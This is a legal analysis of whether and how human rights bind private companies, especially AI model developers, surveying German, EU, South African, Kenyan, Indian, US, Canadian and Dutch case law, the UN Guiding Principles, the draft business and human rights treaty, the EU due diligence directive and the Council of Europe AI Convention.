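German lawyers disagree about how far the Federal Constitutional Court's stadium ban decision reaches. Matthias Ruffert called it a correct decision on its own facts. Verfassungsblog's *Warum der Stadionverbots-Beschluss weit mehr ist als nur Common Sense* (2018) disputes that view, partly because the judges took more than eight years to decide the case. Brandwein's *Die Rechtsprechung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts zur Grundrechtsbindung privater Akteure* (2022) described the consequences as still unsettled.

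A year later, the Federal Constitutional Court used stronger language in *Right to be forgotten I* (2019). A man convicted of a double murder in 1982 left prison in 2002 and found that a search for his name led straight to old articles in the online archive of *Der Spiegel*. The Court overturned a civil judgment against him because the civil judges should have considered how much time had passed and whether the magazine could make the articles harder to find by name.

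In the same decision, the judges discussed a different right, a person's right to control how their data is used. They said this right may bind a private company in a way "close, or even equal to" the way it binds the State if the company is so dominant that its position resembles the State's, or if it provides the framework for public communication. They had in mind companies that are hard to avoid and that sort people using opaque algorithms. This is the most promising passage in German law for a claim against a developer. However, the Court had found that this right did not apply to the man's case, so the passage did not affect the outcome.

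A developer of general-purpose models could deny that it is dominant in this sense, because several companies sell capable models and a dissatisfied customer can switch. That is a fair answer to someone who has merely lost an account, unless the alternatives are much worse or the person's profession has come to depend on one model. But it does not adequately answer the accountant's complaint about her reputation, since she did not choose the chatbot and cannot make her clients use another. The same is true of a job applicant whom ten employers reject because they all rely on one model. Market share may therefore be the wrong measure, and a court could reasonably ask instead how far the injured person could have avoided the model's effects.

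A German judge could require the developer to tell the accountant why it refused her service and to hear her reply, if losing the account seriously affected her life. The Federal Court of Justice required something similar of Facebook in 2021. The judge would not necessarily restore her account.

### Which rights in the EU Charter bind a company?

EU law sometimes goes further than German law and lets one private party rely on a Charter right directly against another. Three judgments show which rights can be used this way.

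In *Association de médiation sociale* (2014), a French employer objected to having a union representative because it had too few staff. French law left several categories of worker out of the count. Agence Europe's *Article 27 of CFREU does not suffice to disapply national provisions* explains that these included apprentices and people on certain job-creation contracts. Excluding them breached an EU directive, but a directive does not by itself impose duties on a private employer. The union therefore relied on Article 27 of the Charter, on workers' right to information and consultation.

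The Court of Justice held that the union could not enforce Article 27 against the employer, even though French law had broken EU law. The article guarantees information and consultation only in the cases and under the conditions that EU and national law provide, so it needs further legislation before it has definite content. *CJEU Case C-176/12 / Judgment* (2014), a case report by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, records that the Court contrasted the article with the ban on age discrimination, which gives people a right they can use without further legislation.

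In 2012 Vera Egenberger, who did not belong to a church, applied for a job with a Protestant organisation that required applicants to belong to one (Siebold, *Holy Orders or Higher Law?*, 2025). In 2018 the Court of Justice in Luxembourg held in her case that the ban on religious discrimination in Article 21(1) of the Charter is "sufficient in itself" to give individuals a right they can rely on in disputes with each other in a field covered by EU law (FRA, *CJEU Case C-414/16 / Judgment*). If the national judge could not reconcile German law with that right, the judge had to set the German rule aside.

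*Bauer*, decided later the same year, joined the claims of two widows whose husbands had died before taking all their paid leave. One husband had worked for the city of Wuppertal and the other for a private business. Under German law, the leave was lost on death and the heirs received nothing. Article 31(2) of the Charter gives every worker the right to paid annual leave, which the Court called "mandatory and unconditional". The right existed without legislation, though legislation might fix the number of days. In FRA's *CJEU Joined Cases C-569/16 and C 570/16 Judgment* (2018), the Court also reasoned that a worker's right to leave necessarily implies a duty on the employer to grant it, so the private employer had to pay.

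For a Charter right to bind a company, the dispute must fall within a field that EU law governs. According to the European e-Justice Portal, an EU rule must actually regulate the matter, and the EU's power to legislate in that field is not enough. The right must also be mandatory, unconditional and clear enough for a judge to apply without further legislation. The judge must first try to interpret national law to fit the right, and may set that law aside only if this fails.

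Many Charter rights fail these conditions. Article 35 grants a right to medical treatment "under the conditions established by national laws and practices", wording much like that on which the French union lost its case. Article 38 sets a consumer protection goal for EU policies but gives individual consumers nothing definite to claim. The right to privacy in Article 7 has no such qualification, but a company's obligations under it depend on other people's competing rights. The Court has mostly applied this right through legislation. In *Google Spain* (2014), it interpreted a data protection directive as letting people have certain search results about them removed. Privacy rights also enter disputes about training mainly through data protection law.

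Whether the accountant could enforce a Charter right against the developer depends largely on whether EU law governs the matter. If the developer closed her account because of her ethnic origin, she could rely on Article 21, since EU legislation bans racial discrimination in the supply of services. If the reason was her religion, she would probably fail, because the corresponding EU legislation covers only employment. If the system mistook her persistence for abuse, she has no obvious Charter right to a chatbot account. Her complaint about the fraud allegation would be stronger under data protection law, which requires personal data to be accurate, than under the Charter alone.

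Opponents of horizontal effect say the Court went too far, and Frantziou notes that they rely on Article 51(1) of the Charter. The CJEU's *Field of Application of the Charter of Fundamental Rights* (2021) explains that this article addresses the Charter to EU bodies and to Member States when they implement EU law. In *Bauer* the Court replied that the article does not address whether individuals may also have duties, and so does not rule this out. That answer is rather weak, because a list of those who must comply normally suggests that others need not, but national courts have to follow it.

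A claimant who can enforce a right directly against a private party may still lose when a court weighs that right against the other party's. Germany's Federal Labour Court awarded Egenberger compensation, but the Constitutional Court annulled that ruling in September 2025 because the labour judges had given too little weight to the church's right to run its own affairs (osna.fm's *Religious Employers Gain Ground in Discrimination Case*). The Federal Labour Court then had to decide the case again, more than thirteen years after she applied for the job. In March 2026 the Court of Justice again weighed a religious employer's autonomy against equal treatment, and held that a Catholic association could not dismiss a worker solely for leaving the Church (Agence Europe's *A Catholic association cannot dismiss an employee solely because she has left*).

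### Constitutions that name private parties

German and EU judges had to extend texts written mainly for public authorities to cover private parties. Other constitutions address private parties expressly. Under section 8(2) of South Africa's 1996 Constitution, a right binds a person or company if it is applicable, given the nature of the right and of the duty it imposes.

South Africa's Constitutional Court applied section 8(2) in *Juma Musjid* (2011). A charitable trust owned the land under a state school in Durban and obtained an order to evict the school. The Court held that the trust, although a private party, had a duty not to impair the pupils' right to basic education. It explained that section 8(2) stops private parties from interfering with rights that people already enjoy, but does not transfer the State's duties to them. The trust did not have to keep the school on its land indefinitely.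 The Court delayed the eviction while the province found the pupils places elsewhere, and then allowed it.

In *Daniels v. Scribante* (2017), the Court held that the Constitution does not rule out positive duties on private parties. Yolanda Daniels lived on a farm in a house without indoor running water or a ceiling. She wanted to fix this at her own expense, but the people in charge of the farm refused. They argued that allowing the work would impose a positive duty on a private owner, who might have to compensate her for it if she left. The Court said that whether such a duty exists depends on factors such as the history behind the right, its purpose and how easily private parties can defeat it.

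In South Africa, the accountant could rely on her right to dignity over the fraud allegation, though this might not improve her position much. In *Khumalo v. Holomisa* (2002), a newspaper sued by a politician relied directly on its right to freedom of expression. The Court agreed that this right could apply between private parties, but left defamation law unchanged because it found that the law already struck a fair balance. The Constitution also forbids anyone, including a company, to discriminate unfairly, but the account closure would be difficult to challenge if it was arbitrary without being discriminatory. *Daniels* might support a more ambitious claim, for example that a developer must provide a way to correct false statements about people, since private companies can easily damage a reputation and only they can repair the model.

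Kenya's 2010 Constitution is broader. Under Article 20(1), the Bill of Rights binds all State organs "and all persons", including companies, and people can bring constitutional petitions directly against a company. Abrham Meareg, Amnesty International researcher Fisseha Tekle and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan organisation, are bringing one against Meta, Facebook's owner. Meareg's father, the Ethiopian professor Meareg Amare, was killed in 2021 after threatening posts about him appeared on Facebook. The petitioners allege that Facebook's recommendation system amplified violent posts during the war in Tigray, according to The Star's *Meta can be sued in Kenya over posts related to Ethiopia violence* (2025).

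The petitioners want an apology, a fund for victims and changes to the algorithm (Katiba Institute, *Court gives go-ahead for landmark case to stop Facebook spreading murder*). Meta argued that Kenyan courts could not hear the case and that its terms of service directed complaints to Delaware. In April 2025 Justice Lawrence Mugambi rejected both arguments, saying that the petition was about the effect on human rights, so neither the terms nor the company's location mattered (Mwananchi, *Blow to Meta as court allows petition by Ethiopians to proceed*).

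The judge also refused to strike out the petition over disputed facts, and certified it for a bench of several judges because it was novel, according to Global Freedom of Expression's *Tekle Fisseha Mengistu and Katiba Institute and 1 Others vs Global Witness* (2025). Amnesty International reported that the file then went to the Chief Justice, who appoints the bench, while Meta sought permission to appeal. The ruling did not decide whether Meta had violated anyone's rights, but it established that the petitioners had an arguable case against a foreign company over the design of its software. A developer of AI models would have reason to take that seriously. The accountant could bring the same kind of petition in Kenya, although a judge might ask why an ordinary defamation claim would not be enough.

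India reached a similar position through its judges. In *Kaushal Kishor* (2023), which arose after a state minister called a gang rape a political conspiracy, a majority of the Supreme Court held that people can enforce the rights to free speech and to life and personal liberty against private parties as well as the State. Justice B. V. Nagarathna disagreed and would generally have left such disputes to ordinary law. Indian courts treat reputation as part of the right to life, so the accountant could cite the case. But the majority said little about which private parties have duties or what those duties are, so she could not tell from it what the developer should have done. For a refusal of service, Article 15(2) is more useful, though it is older and narrower. It bans discrimination in access to shops and restaurants on grounds such as caste and religion, and she would have to persuade a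 judge that a chatbot is comparable to a shop.

### The American state action doctrine

In the United States, by contrast, constitutional rights generally restrain only government, so a claimant must first identify some "state action". In the *Civil Rights Cases* (1883), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on racial discrimination in inns, theatres and public transport because the Fourteenth Amendment applied to the conduct of States, not private owners.

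There are exceptions. In *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), a company that owned an entire town could not punish a woman for handing out religious leaflets on its streets. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the Supreme Court held that state courts could not enforce an agreement between homeowners to keep out black buyers, because court enforcement was itself state action. Similar reasoning helped Lüth ten years later. But American judges have rarely extended *Shelley*, which could otherwise turn almost any private dispute into a constitutional one.

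*How to Tame the 'Digital' Shrew* (2025), a survey of constitutional rights online, reports that federal courts rejected free speech claims by users whom Facebook had blocked, because Facebook is a private company and nobody had shown that its decisions were attributable to the government. A developer would normally be in the same position. The accountant has no constitutional claim over her account unless, for example, officials had pressed the company to close it.

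Her claim about the fraud allegation would come under state defamation law, where the Constitution may help the developer. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), American courts have treated an award of damages for defamation as state action that can violate the speaker's freedom of expression. A private person like the accountant must usually prove at least negligence. In 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI against a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The judge relied partly on OpenAI's warnings about errors and on the user's not having believed the statement. The accountant's case would be stronger because her clients believed what they read.

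The doctrine still allows legislation against private discrimination. In 1964, Congress used its power over trade between the States to ban racial discrimination in hotels and restaurants. Americans therefore depend on legislation for protection that a German or Kenyan claimant might ask a judge to find in the constitution.

### Autonomy, certainty and judges as regulators

A constitutional right enforced against a private party limits that party's freedom, whereas one enforced against the State limits only official power. Many people would object if a judge could review whom they invite to dinner or which customers they take on. German judges share this concern, which is why the Stadium Ban decision rejected any general duty of equal treatment. Supporters of horizontal effect answer that contract and property law already restrict private freedom, so applying constitutional rights between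 private parties does not intrude on an area the State has left alone. They can add that a developer's terms of service work much like legislation for millions of people who had no say in them. The objection about private freedom is strong for individuals and small associations but weaker for a company that sells to the general public. Such a company still has rights of its own, which a judge would have to weigh.

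Legal certainty is a more serious problem for developers. Critics cited in Einvág's *The Fundamental Rights Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argue that direct effect may blur the line between public and private law and make private relationships less stable. Egenberger's case supports this concern. The employer had relied on German law as the courts then understood it, lost six years later because of the Charter, and recovered much of its position seven years after that. A developer choosing training data today could face the same uncertainty in dozens of countries. One answer is that companies already cope with negligence law, which also judges conduct after the event. Courts can also reduce the uncertainty by imposing simple procedural duties that any company can understand, such as giving reasons and hearing the customer.

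The remaining objection is that judges would become regulators. They see one dispute at a time, depend on the evidence the parties bring, and have no staff of engineers. *How to Tame the 'Digital' Shrew* argues that horizontal effect makes the online world more democratic, because private companies now write the rules without public control. That is a good reason not to leave the rules to the companies, but a much weaker reason to have judges write them instead of a legislature, since the public usually does not elect judges either. A better reply to the objection is that courts act mainly where the legislature has not, and that when a ruling rests on an interpretation of ordinary law, the legislature can usually respond with a clearer statute.

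The strength of the objection depends on what the claimant wants. A judge can order a developer to stop repeating a false statement about one accountant, or to explain why it closed her account, without designing a system of regulation. The petitioners in Kenya want much more, including changes to Facebook's algorithm. An order to test every model for defamatory errors before release would be even harder to make, because the judge would have to decide which tests to run and how many errors to tolerate, and no bill of rights specifies either.

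## Does any law place human rights duties on companies themselves?

The non-binding UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights are the fullest international statement of how companies should treat human rights. They say that States have a "duty" to protect people, while companies have a "responsibility" to respect people's rights. John Ruggie, who drafted them for the UN, chose the weaker word for companies to reflect existing treaty law. Under the Principles, companies should respect human rights wherever they operate, including in countries that do not enforce their own laws. The Principles matter in practice mostly because legislators and judges have borrowed from them.

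### Causing harm, contributing to it and being linked to it

Under the Principles, a company may cause harm, contribute to harm that someone else causes, or be directly linked to it through its products, services or business relationships. What it should do depends on which of these applies.

Suppose a debt-collection agency builds a tool on a general-purpose model. The tool sends debtors messages that seem to come from a court and threaten arrest. The model's developer forbids customers to impersonate officials in its terms of use, and its staff don't know about the messages.

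The agency causes this harm, and the developer is probably only linked to it. The Council of Europe explains that a company in that position does not have to provide a remedy itself, though it may help others do so. Under the Principles, the developer should still use its influence, or "leverage", over the agency. It could demand changes to the tool or close the agency's account. It would have little leverage if it had published the model's weights and the agency ran its own copy.

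If the developer's engineers had read the messages and helped the agency make them more effective, the developer would have contributed to the harm. It should then stop contributing and either provide a remedy for the debtors or cooperate in one. A developer can also cause harm without a customer's involvement, for example if its model reveals a debtor's medical history from its training data.

The harder case is a developer that learns of the messages from complaints but keeps taking the agency's money for another six months. In 2017, the UN human rights office considered a similar question about banks and said that a bank linked to a harmful project could come to contribute to the harm if it failed to act over time. The same reasoning would count against the developer, which could stop the messages more easily than most banks could stop a project such as a mine.

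A developer might also contribute to misuse by leaving out an obvious safeguard. Unlike a word processor, a model can compose a threatening letter itself, so it is a weak defence to say that nobody blames word processor companies for threats written with their software. But a model that writes convincing legal letters is also useful to honest lawyers, so it would be unreasonable to say that a developer contributes to every misuse it could have imagined. Much should depend on how likely the misuse was and how much a safeguard would have hindered legitimate users.

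### What human rights due diligence involves

Under the Principles, a company should find out, before anyone complains, how its business harms or could harm people's rights. It should then act on what it finds, check whether its measures work and tell the public what it has done. This process, called human rights due diligence, differs from ordinary risk management because it is about risks to people, including risks that would cost the company nothing.

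A developer would first ask who might be harmed by the model's training and use, and would consult some of those people. It might then remove certain data, add a filter or postpone a release, and would monitor complaints and test results to see whether the change had helped. If it could not address every harm at once, it should begin with those that are most severe or impossible to repair. The Council of Europe says its public reports may omit legitimately confidential information, so how much of its testing it can keep secret is open to argument.

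The first step is difficult for a model with no fixed use. The Council cautiously suggests that companies should carry out AI-specific impact assessments that cover what third parties may do with a system. It does not explain how far a developer should try to anticipate those uses.

More specific guidance for developers has been slow to arrive. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) applies the Principles to States and businesses that buy or use AI but do not develop it. It concentrates on "narrow AI", meaning systems built for particular tasks. The debt-collection agency would find it useful, but the developer would find little about its own decisions. The Working Group does say that the responsibility to respect human rights applies at every stage of an AI system's life, so its focus on buyers and users does not exempt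 developers.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, publishes guidelines with similar expectations for multinational companies. In 2023 it revised them to cover the development, sale and licensing of technology. When the Council of Europe prepared its handbook, it found no general guidance on companies' human rights responsibilities for AI, although the OECD was working on due diligence guidance for trustworthy AI.

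Unlike the UN Principles, the OECD guidelines require each government that adheres to them, including the United States, to maintain an office that hears complaints about companies. One of the debtors could therefore complain about an American developer to the US office. The office could offer mediation and publish a statement, but it could not order the developer to do anything.

### Negotiations on a UN treaty

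In June 2014 the UN Human Rights Council adopted a proposal from Ecuador and South Africa to negotiate a binding treaty on business and human rights. The United States and the EU countries then on the Council voted against it. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UN binding treaty*, a guide to the talks by an organisation that tracks companies' conduct, lists five full drafts between 2018 and 2023. States have since discussed the text article by article, and met for a twelfth session in Geneva from 12 to 16 October 2026.

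Even if States adopted the treaty, it would probably not place duties directly on a developer. The preamble to the *Updated draft legally binding instrument* (2023), from the UN intergovernmental working group on transnational corporations, places the "primary obligation" to respect, protect and fulfil human rights on the State. The main articles would require each State to pass laws on due diligence and company liability, and claimants would then rely on those national laws. Existing treaties use the same indirect method, but this one would give States much less choice about whether to legislate and what to include.

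Some participants want to go further. Huruy (2026) reported from Geneva, in *Un tribunal pour les multinationales*, that the idea of an international tribunal for multinational companies has entered the negotiations. Such a tribunal could fill the gap left by existing human rights courts, but States would have to give it power over companies, and many have hesitated for years over much less ambitious proposals.

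The chair announced in October 2025 that he aimed to finish the treaty within two years, according to ESCR-Net's *UN treaty on business and human rights* (2026), an account by a network of campaigning groups. That target looks optimistic. ESCR-Net reported that participants at consultations in May 2026 were still arguing about the preamble, which the human rights federation FIDH said dwelt too much on the good that businesses can do, and that the chair planned another revised draft. Even a finished treaty would bind only the States that ratified it, and the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, opposed the project from the start.

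### The EU's due diligence directive

The EU has turned parts of the Guiding Principles into law. Its 2024 Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive requires large companies to look for, prevent and end harm to human rights and the environment in their own operations, their subsidiaries and parts of their supply chains. Before the directive took effect, governments and business groups complained about the cost, and the EU cut it back sharply in an amending law, Omnibus I.

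The amended directive applies to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and a turnover above €1.5 billion. The original thresholds were 1,000 employees and €450 million, according to the law firm Eubelius' *Omnibus I package*. *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*, a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, adds that a company from outside the EU is covered if its turnover within the EU is €1.5 billion. The amendments entered into force on 18 March 2026. Member States have until 26 July 2028 to pass the necessary national laws, and companies must comply from 26 July 2029.

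These changes removed about 70% of the companies originally covered. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre cites a count by the Dutch research group SOMO, which found 2,907 companies above the new thresholds. They belong to 1,447 corporate groups, a third of which are headquartered outside the EU.

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta earn far more than €1.5 billion a year in the EU, so the directive should apply to them. Whether it applies to OpenAI and Anthropic depends on their EU revenue. A company with global sales of €15 billion would reach the €1.5 billion threshold if a tenth of them came from the EU. OpenAI and Anthropic could well be above it by 2029. A European developer such as Mistral, in France, may not be covered because it has too few employees. The directive sets no minimum number of employees for non-EU companies, so it could cover an American developer but not a French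 competitor with the same sales and staff.

A developer within the directive's scope would have to examine its suppliers, which would help people who label training data for a contractor in unsafe conditions. The directive would do much less for the debtors, because on the customers' side it covers only certain business partners, such as those that distribute, transport or store a product for the company. The debt-collection agency only uses the developer's product. The debtors could argue that the harm came from the developer's own operations because it designed the model badly, but the directive's drafters were thinking mainly of factories and supply chains, and courts have not yet considered that argument.

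Omnibus I also removed the EU-wide rules on when victims could claim compensation. National authorities will still be able to investigate and fine companies, but victims who want damages will have to base their claims on national law. Three recent cases show how differently national courts respond to such claims.

### Forced labour at a Canadian company's mine

Several Eritrean workers sued Nevsun, a mining company based in Vancouver, over the construction of the Bisha mine in Eritrea. Nevsun owned 60% of the mine through subsidiaries, and the Eritrean State owned the rest. The workers said the State had conscripted them into its military, forced them to work at the mine for contractors and punished them brutally. They claimed damages partly for breaches of customary international law, the unwritten rules that States follow because they regard them as binding. Canadian courts treat these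 rules as part of Canadian common law unless a statute conflicts with them.

Nevsun asked the courts to dismiss the claim before trial. In *Nevsun v. Araya* (2020), the Supreme Court of Canada refused, with four of its nine judges dissenting on whether the workers could sue under customary international law. The majority reasoned that international law has long concerned more than States. Some of its rules, such as the ban on slavery, might bind companies too, so it was not "plain and obvious" that the claim would fail. Two of the dissenters replied that international law did not yet make companies liable in this way and that Canadian judges should not invent such liability.

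The parties settled later in 2020, so no court decided whether international law bound Nevsun or whether Nevsun had broken it. The Supreme Court's ruling remains the leading Canadian authority, but it established only that such a claim can go to trial.

A claimant against a model developer would have to identify a definite rule of customary law that States almost universally accept, persuade the judge that it binds companies, and prove that the developer broke it or was complicit in someone else's breach. If a developer had bought training data from a camp where prisoners labelled images under threat of violence, the ban on forced labour would be a strong starting point. Debtors who received frightening messages from a developer's customer would have no such rule to rely on. International law forbids States to interfere arbitrarily with privacy, but it would be hard to show that States accept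 a customary rule that makes a company responsible for its customer's messages.

### Cisco and the Golden Shield

Cisco, an American maker of networking equipment, faced allegations much closer to a dispute about AI. Members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese government has suppressed since 1999, said Cisco had helped design the Golden Shield, a surveillance system that let the authorities identify and arrest them. Several said officials had tortured them. According to the allegations set out in Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent, Cisco's marketing material in China promised to adapt the technology to the campaign against Falun Gong, and engineers in San Jose, California, kept improving it. No court has decided whether the allegations are true, because Cisco sought to have the case dismissed before trial.

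The claimants relied mainly on the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets federal courts hear claims by foreigners for wrongs "committed in violation of the law of nations". Human rights lawyers had used it since 1980 against torturers and later against companies. The statute gives courts power to hear a case but does not define what a person may sue for, and in 2004 the Supreme Court allowed judges to recognise new claims in limited circumstances. The Court later refused to allow claims over conduct abroad, and then claims against foreign companies.

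On 23 June 2026, the US Supreme Court held in *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026), by six votes to three, that judges may not create new claims under the statute. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that this power belongs to Congress, and that such cases nearly always touch on foreign policy. The Court left in place its earlier assumption that people can sue over three wrongs known in the eighteenth century: piracy, offences against ambassadors and violations of safe conduct. Sotomayor objected that if judges could recognise those three without instructions from Congress, they could also recognise similar ones today. The dissent added that foreign governments may resent the United States for denying their citizens a remedy, and that some had asked American courts to hear such cases.

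One claimant had also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which permits claims only against individuals. The Act applies to someone who "subjects" another person to torture. Eight of the nine justices agreed that merely helping the torturer does not meet that description.

Suppose a foreign police force used a general-purpose model to sort through messages and identify a dissident, then tortured her. After *Cisco*, she could not sue the developer under the Alien Tort Statute even if it had known exactly what the police intended. To sue under the 1991 Act, she would have to prove that a particular executive had subjected her to torture while acting with a foreign government's authority, perhaps by giving the order. Selling the police the model would not be enough. Her remaining options in America would be ordinary claims such as negligence, which do not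 depend on international law.

*Cisco* also weakens claimants' bargaining position. The US Supreme Court acknowledged that few people had won a final judgment under the statute but many had obtained large settlements. *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) points out that these suits were expensive to defend and could last for years. For the American developers in particular, the ruling removes much of the threat that human rights claims under international law used to pose in their home courts.

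### Shell and the Dutch standard of care

Dutch tort law is more flexible. A person or company acts unlawfully if it breaches an unwritten standard of proper social conduct, and judges decide what that standard is. The environmental group Milieudefensie argued that Shell was breaching it by emitting too much carbon dioxide. In 2021 a court in The Hague ordered Shell to cut its emissions by 45% from 2019 levels by 2030. The judges used the rights to life and private life, along with the Guiding Principles, to decide how a careful oil company should behave. The law firm Stewarts' *Is the ruling against Shell two steps forward one step back* observes that the ruling extended to a company a duty of care that Dutch courts had previously imposed on the government.

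The Court of Appeal overturned the order in November 2024. It accepted that Shell had a duty to reduce its emissions, but it could not derive a 45% cut for one company from the cuts scientists said the whole world should make. It also doubted whether an order would reduce the largest part of those emissions, which come from customers burning Shell's products. If Shell stopped reselling other companies' fuel, those customers could buy it elsewhere.

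Milieudefensie appealed, and the Dutch Supreme Court heard the case on 22 May 2026. Shell argued that a binding target would be ineffective and even counterproductive, according to AFP's *Shell clashes with climate activists in Dutch Supreme Court* (2026). In *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026), the legal publisher Chambers expected the court's Advocate General to give an independent opinion in late 2026 or early 2027, and the court to rule around the middle of 2027. Until then, the 2024 ruling is the latest on Shell's duty.

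A Dutch claimant against a model developer would not need to show that a treaty binds the company, which is a considerable advantage over the Canadian route. She would have to prove that the model seriously threatens interests that human rights protect and that a careful developer would have acted differently. The Court of Appeal's reasoning would create two further problems. First, she would need a standard precise enough for a judge to put into an order, but the dangers of AI have no common unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide, and specialists disagree about how to measure most of them. Second, she would have to answer the argument that customers would switch to another developer's model.

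That second argument is less convincing for AI than for petrol. Fuel is much the same from one company to another, but models and their safeguards differ. If one developer's model impersonates a court on request unusually often, correcting it would prevent some harm even if a determined agency switched to another developer's model. The argument becomes stronger when several developers offer models with the same fault.

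A narrower claim might avoid the difficulty over numbers. In April 2026 Milieudefensie brought a second case, against Shell's plans to produce more natural gas (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Netherlands NGO files lawsuit against Shell*, 2026). A claimant could similarly challenge a single decision by an AI developer, such as restoring a feature after the developer's own tests had shown it to be dangerous. A judge could assess that decision without setting a standard for the developer's whole business.

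### Should companies have duties of their own?

In November 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, criticised the way a few technology companies control AI. Euronews' *AI being run in a 'medieval' way, says UN rights chief* (2026) reported his warning that AI may sound futuristic but rests on an age-old narrative of power. A medieval lord could tax, judge and punish people who had no say in his decisions. If a company holds comparable power, it seems odd for human rights to restrain a village council but not the company.

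David Bilchitz, a South African legal scholar, has argued at length that companies have direct human rights duties, notably in *Fundamental Rights and the Legal Obligations of Business* (2021). Bilchitz argues that human rights protect people's most important interests, which a company can damage as badly as a State can. A State's duty to protect people from companies also makes sense only if there is something companies must not do to them. On this view, the treaties already imply duties for companies, even though they provide no court to enforce those duties. Under Bilchitz's approach, a company's duties would differ from a State's, and their extent would depend on factors such as the company's capacity, its social function and the effect of its conduct on vulnerable people.

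The argument explains persuasively why companies can wrong people, but it is less persuasive as an account of existing law. States could have agreed to protect people from private harm while leaving each legislature to decide which private acts to forbid, and the UN Human Rights Committee reads the Covenant this way.

Opponents worry that governments would use corporate duties as an excuse for neglecting their own. In 2003 a UN expert body proposed rules that would have given companies, within their "spheres of influence", many of the same duties as States. Ruggie criticised the rules in 2006, partly because a government and a company with overlapping duties could each blame the other. For example, a health ministry that ignored warnings about a medical chatbot might tell a grieving family to sue the developer. Supporters can reply that the law often holds two parties responsible for the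 same injury. But that stops them from shifting the blame only when a court can hear claims against both. The human rights courts cannot, so a government might still avoid responsibility by blaming the company.

Ruggie also doubted that companies should balance rights against each other, since the public does not elect them. A developer with a direct duty to protect both free expression and privacy would have to decide, probably in private and for millions of people, whether its model may discuss a politician's illness. However, developers already make such decisions when they write their models' rules, and a legal duty would at least give outsiders a standard for criticising them. Whether that is an improvement depends largely on who reviews the decisions. If nobody does, the developer gains the authority of human rights language while giving up very little.

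The objection about balancing has less force against duties to refrain from serious abuse, because a company does not need to weigh competing rights before deciding not to use slaves. An investment tribunal made a similar distinction in *Urbaser v. Argentina* (2016), a dispute over a failed private water company in Greater Buenos Aires. Argentina argued that the investors had violated residents' right to water by not paying for promised improvements. The tribunal accepted that international law can forbid companies to destroy people's rights, but found that they had no duty to supply water unless a contract or national law imposed one. Under that approach, international law would forbid a developer to buy training data from a forced labour camp, but would not require it to test its model for dangers it did not know about. Bilchitz would add that kind of duty for companies with enough power.

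## What have States already required of general-purpose AI developers?

Legislation can turn a State's duties into duties for developers, whether or not human rights themselves bind companies. The Council of Europe's AI Framework Convention (2024) would oblige governments to address the risks that private AI companies create. The EU's AI Act, also from 2024, places duties on the companies themselves.

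### A treaty that lets governments choose

Each party to the Framework Convention must apply it to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, such as a contractor that screens benefit claims for a ministry. Article 3(1)(b) covers the activities of all other private actors, including most of what AI developers do. It requires governments to "address risks and impacts" from those activities and to declare how they will do so. A government may apply the treaty's principles and obligations to these private actors or take "other appropriate measures".

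Under one of those obligations, in Article 16, a government must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must reflect how severe and likely the harm is, continue throughout a system's life, and include monitoring and written records. Where appropriate, they must require testing before a system's first use and after significant changes. The government must also consider whether any uses call for a moratorium or a ban.

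The measures required by Article 16 must take account of a system's "intended use", which suits a system with one purpose better than a general-purpose model. The words "where appropriate" also mean that a government could decide that some developers need not test at all. It would still have to comply with its other human rights obligations, which Article 3(1)(b) expressly preserves.

The Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl, reproduces the declarations made so far under the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. When the EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026, it declared that it would use the AI Act to apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU. Ukraine declared on signing that it would take other appropriate measures, but did not specify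 any.

The EU's commitment is easier to enforce politically, because anyone can compare the treaty with an existing law. But it is narrower than Norway's promise to apply the principles and obligations to "activities of private actors". The EU's three verbs describe what happens once a product reaches the market or a user, whereas the treaty covers a system's whole life, with an exemption for some research. A developer could therefore argue that the EU never promised to apply the treaty to training. This argument is weak for a model the developer later sells in Europe, because the AI Act then requires it to document the training, and the declaration adds that other EU laws may also apply. It is stronger for a model that a company trains and keeps for its own use.

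Ukraine's choice may not be much weaker in practice. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, finds it hard to distinguish clearly between the two options. The treaty's explanatory report accepts that a government may comply without new legislation, and mentions administrative and voluntary measures. A government might therefore rely on a pledge that developers had signed. But the duty to address the risks is still binding, so a pledge that developers ignored would not be enough.

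The treaty does not yet bind anyone. To enter into force, it needs five ratifications, including at least three by member States of the Council of Europe, and then a wait of at least three months. By October 2026 it had 21 signatories, but only the EU had ratified it. The EU is not a member State of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. No EU country has signed separately, so the treaty's entry into force depends on countries such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, which have all signed. The United States signed in September 2024 but has not ratified.

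An unratified treaty can still affect a human rights case. The European Court of Human Rights regularly consults other treaties when it interprets the European Convention, and in *Demir and Baykara v. Turkey* (2008) it drew on provisions that Turkey had never accepted. Stoyanova expects the Framework Convention's principles to guide the development of human rights standards in the same way. A claimant alleging that a State failed to regulate AI could cite Article 16 of the Framework Convention as evidence of what a careful government does, though that evidence would be fairly weak while no State has ratified the treaty.

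### What the negotiators took out

Stoyanova compared the drafts that the Council of Europe published during the negotiations. The first, from June 2022, would have applied to AI activities by public or private actors. It also gave people affected by AI specific rights, including rights to see relevant records, to have a human review a decision and to know that they were dealing with a machine. The July 2023 draft dropped the reference to private actors and most of these rights. The final text still covers telling people that they are dealing with a machine, but no longer as a right.

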